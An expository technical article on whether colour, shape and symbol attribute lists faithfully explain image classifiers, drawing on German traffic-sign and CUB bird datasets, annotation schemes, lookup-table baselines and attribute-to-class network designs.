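# Colour, shape and symbol annotations as explanations for image classifiers: what they can and cannot show

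## What it means to explain a classification by colour, shape and symbol

An attribute explanation is a short list of visible properties, such as colours, shapes and printed symbols, that an image-recognition program outputs together with its answer. It is meant to let people judge the answer without understanding the program's internals. Researchers have built such explanations for birds, aircraft and road signs, among other things. In *Dependency Decomposition and a Reject Option for Explainable Models* (Kronenberger and Haselhoff, 2020), a network receives a photograph of a German road sign and returns the label "speed limit 80", along with the attributes round, red and white, 8 and 0. The list fits an 80 sign exactly, but it is less obvious what a correct list is evidence for, and most of the difficulty of the subject lies in answering that question.

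The program in this example is a classifier, a function that takes an image and returns one label, called a class, from a fixed set. Kronenberger and Haselhoff's classifier is a neural network. It turns pixels into a label through a series of layers, each of which computes numbers, called activations, from the numbers in the layer before. Training adjusts the multipliers in these computations until the last layer gives the right class for most of the training images. Nobody assigns a meaning to the activations in between. One may rise whenever the image contains red, and another may respond to a mixture of edges and shading that has no name.

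An attribute (many papers say "concept") is a nameable visible property of an object, such as a red border, a triangular outline or a bicycle symbol. Engineers can get attributes from a network by attaching extra outputs to its activations and training them on attribute labels, just as they train the class output on class labels. In the simplest design, the class and attribute outputs are separate and share only the earlier layers, so deleting either one after training does not change what the other computes. Other designs feed one output into the other.

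### Heatmaps show where, attribute lists name what

Heatmaps are a more familiar kind of explanation. They overlay colours on the input image, with the strongest colours marking the regions that contributed most to the prediction. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) lists CAM, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients among the classic heatmap methods. All three estimate how much each pixel contributed to the output. A heatmap of the 80 sign might highlight the digits, but it would not show whether the network responded there to the outline of an 8, the contrast of black on white or a smear of dirt.

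*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) makes this complaint in general terms and supports it with an experiment. The experimenters took crops from photographs that a network had classified as a balloon, a racket, volleyballs, a wooden spoon and a rugby ball, and combined them into one image, which the network classified as a basketball. Something in those crops counts towards "basketball" for this network, but a person who saw them highlighted would struggle to name it.

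An attribute list has the opposite gap because it names a property without showing where it is in the image. More importantly, a heatmap method works back from the class output to the pixels, so even with its defects it is at least an attempt to measure what the output depended on. An attribute list in the simple design involves no such step.

Some researchers combine the two forms. Xu, Wang and colleagues (*Where is the Model Looking At?*, 2020) print attributes such as "yellow throat" beside a photograph of a bird and mark the matching region on it. The network in *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) draws boxes around a few regions of the image, scores the importance of each and retrieves example patches that resemble them. In a photograph of an ambulance, the region it scores highest lies on the chevron-style markings. The network finds its concepts without attribute labels, so the reader supplies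 the word "chevron".

### The German traffic-sign benchmark

Traffic signs are convenient for studying these questions, and there is a large public dataset of them, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012), in *Man vs. Computer*, compiled it from about ten hours of daytime video recorded from a car in 2010. Driving past a physical sign produces a sequence of images, called a track, in which the sign grows larger and the light, blur and perspective change. They kept 30 evenly spaced images from each track and dropped classes with fewer than nine tracks, which left 51,840 images of more than 1,700 physical signs in 43 classes. They put each track entirely in either the training set or the test set so that the test would not contain near-copies of the training images. Evidence about attributes needs the same caution, because thirty images of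 one faded sign are much closer to one observation than to thirty.

Networks have nearly solved the classification task. In the 2011 competition, a committee of networks classified 99.46% of the test images correctly, compared with 99.22% for the best human participant and 98.84% for the average one. The leaderboard of the Institut für Neuroinformatik, the institute in Bochum behind the benchmark, also lists a network at 99.71%. However, the dataset has no attribute labels. Its annotation files give only the image size, a box around the sign and, for the training images, a class number, so anyone who wants a label such as "red border" has to add it.

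Colour, shape and symbol annotations are easier to add to road signs than to most other objects because, as Stallkamp and colleagues note, designers used colour, shape, icons and text to make the signs easy for drivers to recognise. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals, an international treaty, sets the rules. UNECE's *Proposal for amendments to Annex 1 and 3* (2021), a United Nations document that reproduces the relevant passage, describes a danger warning sign as an equilateral triangle with a white or yellow ground, a red border and normally a black or dark blue symbol. A country may instead choose a yellow square standing on one corner. According to the consolidated text published by Riigi Teataja, Estonia's official gazette, mandatory signs are circular and usually blue with a white symbol, though a white disc with a red rim and a black symbol is also allowed. The German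 benchmark's mandatory signs are blue. Once a country has made its choices, the attributes of its signs can be listed in a table with one row per class. Kronenberger and Haselhoff's list for the benchmark's 43 classes uses only five colours, four shapes, the ten digits and thirteen symbols.

Attributes describe natural objects less reliably. In *Describing Objects by their Attributes* (Farhadi, Endres and colleagues, 2009), people who labelled everyday objects with 64 attributes agreed with one another only about 84% of the time. A simple classifier given the annotated attributes directly, which ruled out image-recognition errors, identified the class in only 74% of cases.

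If a sign's class fixes its colour, shape and symbol, a network that has identified the class can list all three perfectly, whether or not it used them to identify the class.

### Presence, encoding and use

A reader can take "red border" in the explanation of an 80 sign as one of three claims. The first is presence, meaning that the sign in the photograph has a red border, which anyone can check by looking. The second is encoding, meaning that the network's activations carry the information that the border is red. Checking this requires access to those activations, usually through a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read an attribute from the activations of a finished network. The third and strongest claim is use, meaning that the class output depended on the redness of the border. Checking this requires changing only the border colour, in the image or inside the network,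 and observing what happens to the output. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the output depended on, so faithfulness requires use, not just presence or encoding.

An attribute output can predict a colour accurately even if the network received no colour information. For the 2011 competition, Sermanet and LeCun trained a network on greyscale images, and it classified 98.31% of the test images correctly. If someone attached an attribute output for "red border" to that network, the output could learn to respond whenever the activations indicate a speed limit. It would be right nearly every time, because German speed-limit signs all have red borders. The claim of presence would hold, but the claim of encoding would hold only in the weak sense that a red border follows from the class. The claim of use would be false, because the network's input contained no red.

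In a network that does receive colour, presence and encoding can both hold in the full sense while use still fails. Imagine that one activation, r, measures how red the border is, and that two others, d8 and d0, respond to the digits. The score for the class "speed limit 80" could be

score(80) = a·d8 + b·d0 + 0·r

where a and b are positive weights, while the attribute output for "red border" reads r directly. Repaint the border blue: r drops, "red border" disappears from the list, and the class score stays exactly where it was.

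Such a network is plausible. Speed-limit signs share a round shape and a red border, so only the digits separate an 80 from a 50. (The benchmark also has a sign that ends an 80 limit and carries the same digits, but its diagonal bar distinguishes it without colour.) The errors that Stallkamp and colleagues tabulate are consistent with this. Most of the methods they compared mainly mistook one speed limit for another, getting the general shape right and the number wrong. If a network misread an 80 as a 50, "round, red border" would describe the sign correctly but would not explain the error.

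Other networks seem to need colour. More than 15% of the winning committee's errors came from a single physical sign, a diamond-shaped right-of-way sign with a yellow centre. The committee misclassified about half the images in that track, the ones so overexposed that the yellow had mostly vanished. People generally have no trouble with this class because of its unique shape. The errors suggest that the committee's output depended on the yellow, although overexposure alters more than hue, so this was not a controlled intervention. Whether a classifier uses colour therefore depends on the particular network and cannot be determined by looking at the sign.

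Controlled experiments with probes have also found that networks encode properties they do not use. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images of objects whose shape, texture and colour varied independently, trained networks to classify by one of the three properties, and then trained probes to read the other two. Those two properties were uncorrelated with the label, so relying on them would not have improved classification. They were harder to read than in an untrained network, but the probes still recovered them above chance. A probe could even read colour perfectly from the upper layers of an untrained network with random weights.

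*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives a sharper example. AlexNet, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, relies more on texture than shape when it chooses a class. Yet on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, probes on its convolutional layers (the layers that scan the image for local patterns) identified the shape 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6%. In ResNet-50, which also favours texture, probes identified the texture more often than the shape, 80.9% against 66.2%. How well a probe can identify a property is therefore at best a loose guide to how much that property influences the classifier's decision.

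Signs add a complication because their colours and shapes tend to go together. When Hermann and Lampinen made two properties equally good predictors of the label, the trained networks represented colour better than shape, and shape better than texture. A sign network might therefore rely more on colour wherever colour suffices, but this is a guess based on synthetic images, and the greyscale entry shows that good accuracy does not require colour.

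### How attributes came to serve as explanations

The researchers who brought attributes into object recognition were not trying to explain classifiers. Farhadi and colleagues wanted systems to describe objects rather than only name them, so that a system could report a "spotty dog" instead of just a dog, or describe an object it could not name. Ferrari and Zisserman had already worked on simple colours and textures; Farhadi and colleagues added shapes, parts and materials.

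Farhadi and colleagues saw that a detector could be wrong even about whether an attribute was present. Most wheels in their main dataset were surrounded by metal, so a "wheel" detector might learn to detect metal instead and fail on a wooden carriage. The "wheel" and "metallic" labels had a correlation of 0.71 in that dataset, but only 0.17 in a second dataset the team had assembled from different kinds of object. On the second dataset, the outputs of the two detectors still had a correlation of 0.56. When the team restricted training to image features that separate, for example, cars with visible wheels from cars without, the correlation between the outputs fell to 0.28.

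Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, used attributes to recognise classes for which they had no training images. Their dataset pairs over 30,000 photographs of animals in 50 classes with a table that describes each class by 85 attributes. A system can learn the attributes from some animals, predict them for a photograph of an unfamiliar one, and pick the class whose row in the table fits best. Because the system chooses the class from its attribute predictions, the attributes are necessarily part of how it decides. Qian, Yue and colleagues (2016), in *Traffic sign recognition using visual attribute learning and convolutional neural network*, also used learned attributes for recognition, in this case of road signs.

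Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) took the step to explanation in *Generating Visual Explanations*. They distinguished introspection, which explains how a model arrives at its output ("because filter 2 has a high activation"), from justification, which explains how the visible evidence is compatible with that output ("because it has red eyes"). They chose justification because they considered it more useful to non-experts. In their view, a good justification has to both fit the image and discriminate between classes. A white neck and a black back fit a western grebe but also a Laysan albatross, so it takes the red eye to tell them apart. By that standard, "round, red and white" is a poor explanation of "speed limit 80", and "8, 0" is a good one.

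The sentence generator built by Hendricks and colleagues receives features of the image together with the predicted class. During training, it is rewarded for sentences that let a separate model guess the species from the text alone. Neither the inputs nor the reward ties the sentence to what the classifier depended on. An attribute in the sentence can even come from the class rather than the image. For example, the generator might mistake a red eye for a red eyebrow from the image alone, and information about the species can correct the mistake. Hendricks and colleagues count this as an advantage. The corrected sentence is more likely to be true of the bird, but it is weaker evidence that the network detected a red eye in the pixels. Xu and colleagues later objected that the causal link between predictions and such explanations remained weak.

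Kronenberger and Haselhoff's lists for traffic signs inherit the ambiguity. In introducing their approach they describe an explanation as a sentence with the attributes "that have contributed to the decision process", which is a claim about use. Their formal definition takes the most probable combination of class y and attributes z for an image x,

(ŷ, ẑ) = argmax p(y, z | x)

and they gloss the result as explaining the decision by the attributes visible in the image, which is a claim about presence. An explanation in this sense, they add, requires no knowledge of the dependencies inside the network.

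## How attribute labels are made: per class, per image and per object

A network learns to predict "red border" from images that people have labelled "red border", and its predictions are then checked against labels of the same kind. Attribute accuracy, the share of predicted attributes that match the annotated ones, therefore depends on both the network and how the annotators worked. Annotators can describe each class once, each image as a whole, or each object inside a box.

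### Two attribute tables for German signs

Kronenberger and Haselhoff described each of the benchmark's 43 classes once, in a table that lists the sign's main colour, border colour and shape, plus any digits and symbols printed on it. A class-level label is one that researchers copy from such a table to every image of a class. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (2023), drew up a second table for the same signs, with 43 attributes: four main colours, two border colours, four shapes, eight digits and 25 symbols.

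The differences between the tables affect what an explanation can contain. Heidemann and her co-authors dropped black from the colours and added arrows. They also dropped the digits 4 and 9, which appear on none of the benchmark's speed limits. Kronenberger and Haselhoff's thirteen symbols include no arrow, so "turn left" and "turn right" have identical entries in their table, and a reader cannot tell from even a fully correct attribute list which of the two signs the network saw. Neither table records where a symbol sits, which way a triangle points or how often a digit occurs, so a 100 sign gets the attributes 1 and 0, just as a 10 sign would.

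In both cases the researchers decided the labels themselves. The tables have no entry for "cannot tell", though the design of a sign hardly needs one. *Accelerating Road Sign Ground Truth Construction with Knowledge Graph and Machine Learning* (Kim, Henson and colleagues, 2020) gives some idea of how reliable such descriptions are when crowdworkers write them. The workers saw official template drawings of German and American signs, so they did not have to deal with dirt, blur or bad light. One worker described each template, choosing the plate shape, background colour, border colour and icons from menus and typing in any text, and an expert then reviewed the answers. On most questions about shapes, icons and text, 98% of the answers were correct. A handful of workers got colours such as yellow and orange wrong, possibly because of their screens. On questions about units and variants, which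 require understanding the sign as well as looking at it, 35% of the answers were wrong. Some workers, for example, entered "miles" for a limit in miles per hour.

A class table describes a sign as designed, which may differ from how it looks in a given photograph. If the sun has bleached a red border to pale pink, the class-level label is still "red border". Both tables would also label the benchmark's overexposed images of the right-of-way sign "yellow", so a network that reported the colour visible in them would be marked wrong.

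### Birds made uniform by majority vote

The bird dataset Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB) was originally labelled photograph by photograph. Its 11,788 photographs cover 200 species, and its 312 yes-or-no attributes describe features such as wing colour and bill shape. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used CUB to train networks that first predict the attributes and then compute the species from those predictions. They found the labels noisy. Each came from a single crowdworker with no expertise in birds, and one worker might call a belly red where another chose "rufous", a reddish brown.

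Koh and colleagues dealt with this by taking a majority vote within each species. If workers marked black wings on more than half of the crows in the data, every crow gets the label "black wings". Koh and colleagues then dropped every attribute that fewer than ten species had, which left 112. The remaining colour attributes describe body parts such as the wing, throat, leg and crown, and the shape attributes describe the bill, wings, tail and whole bird.

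The vote removes individual workers' mistakes, but it also removes real differences between birds of the same species. Males and females can differ in colour, as can young and adult birds, and Koh and colleagues acknowledge these exceptions. Hidden parts are a bigger problem for treating the labels as evidence. If a bird with grey legs is sitting in grass that hides them, its label is still "grey legs". The only way to get this label right is to recognise the species, or something correlated with it, and infer the leg colour. CUB records which parts are visible in each photograph, but Koh and colleagues did not use that information in training.

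*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) measures how much the vote changed the labels by comparing the workers' labels for each photograph with the labels for its species. The two agree on about 82% of image–attribute pairs. Among the labels the workers were most certain of, about 55% of the pairs, agreement is still only about 84%. Someone who perfectly reproduced the workers' labels for every photograph would therefore score about 82% against the species labels.

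Koh and colleagues' networks scored about 97% against those labels. Part of the gap between 82% and 97% may be due to worker error, which a network trained on cleaned labels need not repeat, and according to the audit, 82% is not a strict ceiling. But a network cannot see a leg that is hidden in the image, so at least some of the 97% must come from inferring attributes from the species or from other features that accompany them.

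### Labels for single images

CUB's original labels are image-level labels, which describe a whole photograph and don't record where the attribute is. ImageNet's attribute labels, which cover 9,600 images and 25 attributes, strictly describe one object in each image, although they look like image-level labels because they come as a matrix with one row per image and one column per attribute. According to ImageNet's *attrs README*, the workers saw only the part of each image inside the first box that earlier annotators had drawn around an object. This cropping prevents workers from labelling a white dog "red" because of a red car in the background.

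Workers also had to mark a colour if it covered a significant part of the object, at least 25%, according to the summary of the instructions in the University of Colorado's lecture slides *04 Attributes*. Any other attribute applied if a person would use it to describe the object as a whole. A threshold makes the answers more consistent, but nearly identical objects can get different labels if they fall on either side of it. On a white disc with a red rim, the rim covers 25% of the area when its width is about 13% of the disc's radius. A slightly narrower rim makes the sign "not red", and a slightly wider one makes it both red and white. The tables for German signs avoid this problem by treating the border and the main area separately, which is possible only because all signs have the same few parts.

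For ImageNet's attribute labels, three or four workers answered yes or no for each image and attribute. A label is positive or negative only if they reached a consensus. Otherwise the matrix contains a 0, for "ambiguous". Each batch also included six images with known answers to check the workers. Workers who could not tell had to guess, because they could choose only yes or no, and their doubt shows up in the data only if the guesses differed. A 0 can therefore mean that the photograph was too dark, that the object was a borderline turquoise or that a worker was careless.

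In *Attribute Learning in Large-Scale Datasets* (2010), Russakovsky and Fei-Fei labelled attributes to find visual links between unrelated categories and to recognise categories without training images, not to support explanations. Setting doubtful labels aside does little harm for those purposes, but the doubtful images are among the most informative for testing an explanation, because they are where the attribute in the picture is most likely to differ from the one expected of the class.

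### Labels for objects in boxes

An object-level label applies to one marked object or part, so in a scene with a yellow hydrant and a black car, each colour label is tied to its own object. Datasets with object-level labels differ most in what the absence of a label means.

For Visual Genome, a collection of about 108,000 images, Krishna, Zhu and colleagues (2016, *Connecting Language and Vision Using Crowdsourced Dense Image Annotations*) had workers draw boxes around regions and describe them in their own words, rather than work through a list of attributes. From the phrase "yellow fire hydrant" they extracted the object "fire hydrant" and the attribute "yellow", and linked both to entries in WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. WordNet defines yellow as the colour between green and orange, which fixes the sense of the word but not the point where yellow turns into orange.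 The average image has 21 objects and 18 attributes, less than one attribute per object. People mention what strikes them, and few would write "round wheel", so an object without the attribute "round" may still be round.

The Visual Attributes in the Wild dataset records each of 620 attributes as present, absent or unknown for a given object. Its test set has 224,855 present or absent labels for 31,819 objects, about seven per object, so nearly 99% of the entries are unknown. Some of these unknown entries are implied by other labels. For example, an annotator who has marked a jacket "navy blue" may not mark it "blue" too. If the unmarked "blue" were treated as absent, a network would be trained to classify navy blue objects as not blue. *Evaluating Attribute Comprehension in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which used the dataset as a test, filled in such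 implied labels, bringing the total to 396,242.

The University of Freiburg's *Open-vocabulary Attribute Detection* uses the same three values but leaves far fewer gaps. One of its street scenes contains 13 objects, including traffic lights, cars and a hydrant, with 117 attributes each. Of these 1,521 labels, 85 are positive, 942 negative and 494 unknown. The hydrant is labelled yellow, metallic and upright, while one car has every colour marked unknown. Many of the negative labels are trivially true, such as those for blond hair and an angry expression on the hydrant. The attribute list has many colours, materials and patterns but no geometric shapes such as round or triangular, so it would be of limited use for road signs.

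Klugmann, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *No Need to Sacrifice Data Quality for Quantity*, collected object-level labels for traffic signs. They took 3,957 street photographs from the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset, which has images from around the world, and had professional annotators answer six questions about each of 21,678 boxed signs. Two of the questions were about the sign's shape (rectangle, diamond, triangle, octagon, circle or other) and whether it has a border. The others covered occlusion (asked in two degrees), which side of the sign is visible, and its condition, with choices including blurry, dirty and damaged. None covered colours or symbols, but the labels do record details that a class table cannot, such as whether a particular sign is dirty or partly hidden.

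Every question also had the answer "can't solve", and five annotators answered each one. Klugmann and colleagues can reduce the five answers to the majority answer or keep the proportions as a soft label, for example 80% "yes" and 20% "no". They also compute an ambiguity score between 0 and 1. It depends on how evenly the annotators split between the proper answers and, separately, on how many of them chose "can't solve":

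ambiguity = 1 − (η/2) · C/(C − 1) · Σ |pₖ − 1/C|

Here C is the number of proper answers, pₖ is the share of answer k among those who gave a proper answer, and η is a factor equal to 1 if nobody chose "can't solve" and 0.4 if one annotator in five did. For the border question, five "yes" answers give an ambiguity of 0. Four "yes" and one "no" give 0.4, while four "yes" and one "can't solve" give 0.6. A single "can't solve" therefore raises the ambiguity more than a single contrary answer does. This seems reasonable for small or distant signs, though the value 0.4 for η was chosen rather than measured.

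Borders were harder than shapes. Klugmann and colleagues trained a network to predict the annotators' answers and found that it matched the majority on 94.1% of the shape questions but only 79.8% of the border questions. They also estimated that they could leave roughly 76 to 87% of the shape answers and 26 to 35% of the border answers to the network while keeping about 99% of those answers correct. Both sign tables list the border of every class that has one, but don't indicate that it is often hard to see.

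Some labelling schemes discard "cannot tell" answers. To evaluate *GELDA* (2023), a system that labels datasets automatically, twelve annotators described images of birds, cars, clothes and rooms and could answer "unknown". If "unknown" won the vote, the researchers replaced it with the next most common answer, if there was one. An image that most annotators found undecidable could therefore enter the evaluation with a definite attribute chosen by a minority.

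Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, went furthest in linking attributes to regions of an image. For about 26,000 ImageNet photographs, workers marked 18 attributes such as "wheels", "text" and "rectangular", and then outlined where each one occurs. The workers had to pass an entrance test, and about 5% of the images they received had known answers. On those images, 81% of the attributes they marked were present, and they missed 16% of the attributes that were present. Attributes marked by mistake could be removed at the outlining stage, but missed ones could not be added.

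### Vision-language models as annotators

Vision-language models, which process images and text together, can label thousands of images in the time a person needs for a few. A researcher supplies a phrase such as "grey legs" and receives a label or a score for each image. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares labels from three such models with existing annotations. CLIP scores how well a phrase matches an image, Grounding DINO draws a box around what the phrase describes, and LLaVA answers a yes-or-no question. The table gives precision, the share of attributes labelled present that really are present, followed by recall, the share of present attributes that the model found.

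| Model | Synthetic 3D shapes | Celebrity faces | CUB birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

The labels were worst for the simplest images, computer-generated scenes of plain coloured objects. All three models did badly on these, although people would find them easy to label. Debole and colleagues suspect that the models can recognise the colours and shapes but were trained on few images of this kind. Machine-made labels may therefore be unreliable for testing explanations on synthetic signs.

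Grounding DINO's high precision and recall on birds may be misleading. The 112 attributes are those kept after Koh and colleagues' vote, so the reference labels presumably describe the species, not the individual photograph. CUB's own workers, who looked at the photographs, agreed with the species labels only about 82% of the time. That figure is not directly comparable with precision and recall, but a high score against species labels does not establish that the model detected the attribute in each photograph.

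These models were modest even in 2025. Debole and colleagues chose them because researchers commonly used them for this job, and noted that larger ones might do better at a higher cost. More recent comparisons show better results. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of image generators, gave a vision-language model the same instructions as its human annotators. In four of five experiments, the model agreed with an individual annotator about as often as two annotators agreed with each other. In the other experiment, the images had been altered to remove a baseball bat's identity while keeping its shape. The annotators no longer recognised 114 of the stick-like objects as bats, but the model called 53 of them clear bats. Its agreement with the annotators was 49%, against 79% among the annotators themselves. The model failed where an object still resembled its category without clearly belonging to it,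 as can happen with a bleached or half-covered sign.

When human and machine labels disagree, the machine can be right. *Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?* (2026) examines images that several models jointly marked as having an attribute and people had marked as lacking it. People had probably overlooked the attribute in 14% of 395 images for hair colour and 10% of 382 for gender. Combining human and machine labels may work better than using either alone. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) proposes correcting machine labels with a small number of human ones, because networks trained only on machine labels can learn attributes that do not match their names.

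### What a lookup table would score

With class-level labels, the attribute accuracy that a program reaches by predicting the class and looking up its row in the table is the class-table baseline. If the classifier is right on a share a of the images, the baseline for attribute j is

Aⱼ = a + (1 − a) · sⱼ

where sⱼ is the share of the classifier's errors in which the true class and the predicted class have the same value for attribute j. Whenever the class is right, the whole row is right, so Aⱼ can never be lower than a.

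Suppose a program looks up a sign's attributes from the class that a classifier predicts, and the classifier gets 980 of 1,000 signs right. Of its 20 errors, 14 confuse one speed limit with another, four confuse one red-edged warning triangle with another, and two confuse a speed limit with a blue arrow sign. "Red border" is wrong only in the last two cases, so its accuracy is 99.8%. "Round" is always right, because speed limits and arrow signs are both round. If six of the speed-limit errors confuse an 80 with a limit that has no 8, the digit 8 is wrong six times and its accuracy is 99.4%. All three attributes score above the classifier's 98%, although the program has no attribute detector. A score of 99% on these signs is therefore not enough to show that a model does more than this lookup.

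Koh and colleagues' ordinary classifier, trained on the CUB bird images without attributes, got 82.5% of the species right. Suppose we looked up each bird's attributes from its predicted species. For an attribute that one species in ten has, two species picked at random differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), so even if the classifier's errors were completely random, the lookup would be wrong on only about 3% of images (0.175 × 0.18). For an attribute that one species in five has, it would be wrong on about 6%. Both error rates should be lower in practice, because real classifiers tend to confuse birds that look alike. Koh and colleagues' own attribute-predicting networks had attribute errors between 3.1% and 3.4%. The lookup estimate is rough and should be checked on the real predictions, but it suggests that 97% attribute accuracy on CUB is not far from what the species alone would give.

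When attributes are labelled per image, a program can't guarantee a perfect score by identifying the species and looking up its attributes. In CUB, the workers' image labels agree with the species labels about 82% of the time, so such a program would score only about 82% against the workers even if it identified every species correctly. A network that did clearly better on new photographs would have to be using something that varies between birds of the same species. This could be the attribute itself, or a pose or lighting condition that led the workers to make predictable errors.

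### Rare attributes and balanced accuracy

Most attributes are absent from most images, which makes plain accuracy misleading even without a lookup. If the 43 sign classes are equally frequent, an attribute that belongs to only one of them, such as the bicycle symbol, is present in about 2% of the images, so always predicting "absent" is right about 98% of the time. In the Freiburg street scene, the same strategy would be right on 942 of the 1,027 known labels, or 92%. For CUB, Koh and colleagues give an average ratio of present to absent labels of about 1 to 9. They gave the rarer positive labels more weight in training so that the network would not learn to predict "absent" every time.

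Balanced accuracy does not give a high score to an output that always answers "no" for a rare attribute. It averages the share of images with the attribute in which the output finds it and the share of images without the attribute in which the output correctly reports nothing. Always answering "no" gives 0% on the first and 100% on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. Suppose 20 of 1,000 images show a bicycle symbol, and an output finds 15 of the 20 but also reports a bicycle on 30 of the other 980. Its plain accuracy is 96.5%, lower than the 98% for always answering "no", but its balanced accuracy is about 86%, the average of 75% and about 97%.

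An explanation usually lists only the attributes that the network reports as present, and balanced accuracy doesn't show how often those reports are right. In the example, the word "bicycle" appears in 45 explanations and is right in 15 of them, so it is wrong two times out of three. Any report should therefore give precision alongside balanced accuracy. For rare attributes, Debole and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random image with the attribute gets a higher score than a random image without it. Like balanced accuracy, this measure ignores how common the attribute is.

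None of these measures shows whether a model detected an attribute in the image or looked it up from the class it predicted. A classifier that recognises 98% of the bicycle signs and almost never reports one by mistake can take the "bicycle" label from the class table alone and reach a balanced accuracy of about 99% on that attribute, with high precision.

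## Attributes predicted beside the class: the traffic-sign networks and their reject option

A lookup table can supply nearly perfect attributes for a German road sign once a classifier has predicted its class. Kronenberger and Haselhoff trained several networks on the same signs. In some, the attribute outputs receive the predicted class, much as a lookup table would. In others, the class output receives the attributes, and in one, the two are not connected. They then used the attributes to decide when to reject a predicted class. The attributes that scored best were not the most useful for finding mistakes.

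### One probability, two factorisations

Each network estimates the joint probability p(y, z | x), which is how likely class y and attribute list z are to occur together, given the image x. The chain rule of probability splits it in two ways:

p(y, z | x) = p(y | x) · p(z | y, x)

p(y, z | x) = p(z | x) · p(y | z, x)

The first factorisation starts with the class, then predicts the attributes from the class and the image. The second starts with the attributes. Both are exact, so neither implies that the class causes the attributes or the reverse. Suppose a blurred sign is an 80 with probability 0.7 and a 50 with probability 0.3. The first factorisation multiplies 0.7 for the class 80 by 1 for the digit 8, since every 80 sign has one. The second multiplies 0.7 for the digit 8 by 1 for the class 80, which also gives 0.7. The order matters only when building the network, because the part that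 computes the second factor needs the result of the first as an input.

A third formula, p(y | x) · p(z | x), holds only if class and attributes are independent given the image. For the blurred sign they aren't, so the formula gives a probability of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3) to an 80 sign with a 5 on it, which doesn't exist.

Kronenberger and Haselhoff built five models with attribute outputs, plus a reference model, M-REF, that predicts only the class. M-FI, for "full independence", uses the third formula. Its class and attribute outputs share the convolutional layers, but neither receives the other's result. M-IACD passes information from the class to the attributes. M-DACD also links the attributes in a fixed order, so that the output for one attribute can depend on others. M-CDIA and M-CDDA instead feed the attributes into the class output, and M-CDDA also links the attributes to one another.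 In these two models the class output also receives the image features, unlike in networks where the attributes are its only input.

In the models that feed the class prediction to the attribute outputs, the class predictions are mostly wrong early in training, so the attribute outputs would learn from bad inputs. Kronenberger and Haselhoff therefore gave the attribute outputs the true class during the first iterations, a technique called teacher forcing. With class-level labels, however, an attribute output that receives the true class can fit its labels for real signs by learning which attribute value goes with each class and ignoring the image.

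### Where the network reads colour, shape and symbol

The networks are reduced versions of AlexNet and take images of 48 by 48 pixels. Their attribute outputs branch off at different depths. They predict colours from the activations after the second convolutional layer, shapes from those after the third, and digits and symbols from those after the fourth. The reasoning is that representations grow more complicated with depth, so a simple property should be readable from an early layer. Branching after only two convolutional layers limits what the colour output can learn, but in M-IACD and M-DACD this output also receives the class, which depends on all the layers.

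A network trained only on real signs can't learn to separate attributes that always occur together. In this benchmark the priority-road sign is the only square one and the only one with a yellow main area, so a "square" output trained on real signs could just as well respond to yellow. Kronenberger and Haselhoff therefore added synthetic signs, with colours, shapes and symbols sampled from the original dataset, including squares in other colours. The synthetic signs make up about 39% of the data and are also the main obstacle to the table-learning shortcut, because a red square has no row in the table. The paper does not explain what class label such a sign gets, or whether the test images include any.

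*Attack logics, not outputs* (2026) describes a set of artificial signs that takes the idea further. Its 7,227 images combine five shapes, five colour schemes and the usual symbols on random backgrounds. All shapes and colours occur equally often, and each symbol appears at least 15 times. The set includes blue, diamond-shaped stop signs and yellow, triangular 100 km/h signs. Without such images, "octagon" and "STOP" would be indistinguishable, because the stop sign is the only real sign with either.

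### The accuracy gain and its possible causes

The following table gives the accuracy of all six models before any rejection.

| Model | Flow of information | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-REF | no attribute outputs | 92.20% | – |
| M-FI | none between class and attributes | 92.34% | 84.95% |
| M-IACD | class to attributes | 90.75% | 87.36% |
| M-DACD | class to attributes, and among attributes | 92.03% | 89.85% |
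| M-CDIA | attributes to class | 98.04% | 88.28% |
| M-CDDA | attributes to class, and among attributes | 97.86% | 89.78% |

Feeding the attributes into the class output cuts the errors by three quarters, from 780 per 10,000 signs in M-REF to 196 in M-CDIA. Kronenberger and Haselhoff credit both the knowledge about attributes and "the additional parameters available in the network", so the improvement does not by itself show that M-CDIA recognises an 80 sign by its red colour, round shape and digits.

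M-REF has about 290,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the other models have 4.6 to 4.8 million, roughly sixteen times as many. M-FI is one of the larger models and gained only 0.14 points, so extra parameters alone do not guarantee an improvement. But M-FI is a poor control because its class output never receives what the attribute branches compute, so the extra parameters can't help the class directly. In M-CDIA, the class output does receive what the branches compute. Because those branches start at the second, third and fourth layers, they also give the class output a second route to early image features, which might help regardless of what the branches were trained to predict. A better control would keep the wiring of M-CDIA and train the branches on shuffled attribute labels. If accuracy stayed near 98%, the attributes would not be the reason for the gain.

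The reference model is also weak. Its accuracy of 92.20% is far below the average person's score in the 2011 competition, and even M-CDIA falls slightly short of Sermanet and LeCun's greyscale network. *Comparing Performance of Preprocessing Techniques for Traffic Sign Recognition Using a HOG-SVM* (2025) lists a network from 2023 at 99.91%. Many kinds of changes could improve a model that makes 780 errors in 10,000, but the same changes may not help the 2023 network, which makes nine.

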